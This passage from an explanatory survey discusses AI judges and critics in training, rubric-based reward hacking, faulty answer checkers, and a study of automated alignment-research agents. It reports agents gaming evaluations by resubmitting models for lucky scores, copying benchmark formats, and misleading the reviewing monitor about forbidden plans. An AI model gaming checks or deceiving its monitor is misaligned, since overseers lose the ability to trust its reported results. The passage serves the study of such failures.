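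Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, went further with Kimi K2 by updating the judge during training, according to its 2025 report. Kimi K2 writes several answers to an open-ended prompt and then, acting as a critic, compares them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria express general values, others target known forms of reward hacking, and people write a third group for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot first trains the critic on preference datasets, then keeps updating it during reinforcement learning on Kimi K2's latest answers to problems that have a verifiable reward.

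This design aims to keep the critic up to date by changing it with the model, and to prevent drift by correcting it against answer keys and tests. It is unclear whether this correction carries over to other kinds of tasks. A critic that learns to recognise wrong proofs may become more careful in general, or it may learn only about proofs. The report presents the transfer as a benefit of the design but does not compare the updated critic with a frozen one.

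### When the criteria or the checks are wrong

Developers now commonly use written criteria to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers first used AI feedback in place of human preference labels, then to evaluate models, and more recently to assign rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for an answer.

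A model can satisfy a rubric without writing a better answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with the rubric preferred the trained model to the base model in 606 of 687 comparisons, whereas judges without the rubric mostly preferred the base model. Many grading errors came from giving full credit for partial work. If a criterion asked for three separately explained items, the judge might accept a list of several items with no explanations. Criteria that reward the presence of some content are especially easy to exploit, because the model can add more of it.

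*RLVP* (2026) tested whether a model's own criticism could be used to reward it for following rules while working towards an answer. The critic missed nearly every violation of rules that depend on earlier steps, such as reading a file before overwriting it, even when it was given the rules. Larger critics did no better. In another test, every attempt at the task failed, so the model could not learn from the outcomes. Training with a fixed rule that penalised violations worked in every run. Training on the critic's verdicts achieved nothing, even though the critic also caught every violation in this test.

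Freezing the critic made no difference, which the paper attributes to the critic's false alarms, which affected about 6 percent of cases. Even that rate can matter a great deal when violations are rare. If 20 steps in 1,000 break a rule, a critic that flags all 20 and 6 percent of the other 980 raises about 59 false alarms. About three out of four penalties would then fall on steps that broke no rule.

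Outside checks can fail too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models unrelated to Kimi K2, reports that many of the tasks an agent failed in all four attempts were themselves faulty, most often because the reference solution and the program that checks answers shared the same mistake. The program then accepted the wrong reference and rejected every correct answer. The developers now trust a very low score only after an independent check has substituted the expected answer back into the original problem.

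They also describe a real failure in a materials-science task, where all four attempts converted a quantity from $\mathrm{GPa}^{-1}$ to $\mathrm{TPa}^{-1}$ by dividing by 1,000 instead of multiplying. If the four final answers also agreed, a majority vote would not have caught the error.

### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported on AI agents that do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce one known failure at a time. The researchers chose ten failures that have public tests. The version on Anthropic's blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

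| Failure | Behaviour the tests penalise |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request disguised to get past safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in data or in a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | Saying, under pressure, something the model knows to be false |
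| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the content |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it does not know |

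Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, wrote a short paper proposing a method, and submitted its code to a monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor rejected any method that copied behaviour from a stronger model or used benchmark data. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks.

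Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They took the geometric mean over the benchmarks, which favours even progress. A method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 5 percent on a third has an ordinary average of 42 percent but a geometric mean of only 26 percent. A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

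For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the baseline in nearly every comparison under Petri, a tool that probes a model's behaviour in simulated conversations. The variety of tests seems to have mattered, because agents that optimised for a single benchmark did not find methods that generalised.

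Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways, both of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs after every test. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would on average be about 8 points above the true value. There were only about four human ideas per failure, each averaged over three training runs, so luck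 could raise the best human score much less. Researchers at the leading laboratories might also have had better ideas, or more time to develop them.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fall into more than one group. None of the 39 became a reported method, although one lucky rerun reached the top three. The true number may be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on each suspected case and may overlook the same things as the agents. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

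In another experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with around 2,400 examples, raised the checkpoint's Petri-based alignment score to 65 percent. The released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Petri had been an independent test for the small models, but this time the agents were optimising for it. Anthropic also notes that it did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

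### Research agents and self-enhancement

A model that does research does much more than one that learns from its own comparisons. Anthropic's agents read papers, designed methods, wrote code and interpreted results. Their own parameters did not change, and the models they trained were mostly small ones from other developers. The decisive feedback came from benchmarks that people had chosen. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier built similar agents to study how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Such research on training signals can succeed even if the agent would be a poor judge of its own answers.

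The two activities overlap. In Chen and colleagues' study, 74 percent of the methods used text that the model in training had written. Of the methods aimed at sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own answers that did not flatter the user. The agents thus often chose a form of self-training that used rules and benchmarks instead of the model's opinion. The experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 comes close to Kim and colleagues' definition of self-enhancement, because the two models were similar in ability and people were little involved in the process.

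Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) observes that frontier models already help develop their successors. If such agents move on to questions without good benchmarks, unreliable judges will again be a problem, on a larger scale. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers could then be confident that a model is aligned when it is not, even if no agent tried to cheat.

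### What developers' accounts leave out

A report on a released model usually describes many changes at once. DeepSeek-V3 differs from its predecessor in its design, pretraining data, fine-tuning data and rewards, so its better results cannot be attributed to its voted evaluations. To isolate their effect, the developers would have to train the same checkpoint on the same prompts with and without the self-feedback. The comparison by Lee and colleagues comes closest to this, but it used models from 2023 and covered only one phase of training.

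Even that experiment would not measure the effect of repetition. Kimi K2's critic changes throughout training, and its errors could take a while to appear in the model's answers, as they did in the safety experiment with reversed labels. A final benchmark score would not show whether the critic had become better or worse during training. Developers are also more likely to publish a method that produced a successful model than one they abandoned, so their reports probably understate how often self-feedback fails.

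Developers could provide some of the missing evidence with little effort. Zhu and colleagues could tell a healthy training run from a badly damaged one with as few as 32 outside labels. A developer could label a few hundred of the current model's answers at several points in training and publish the judge's accuracy each time, without revealing the model's parameters or training data.
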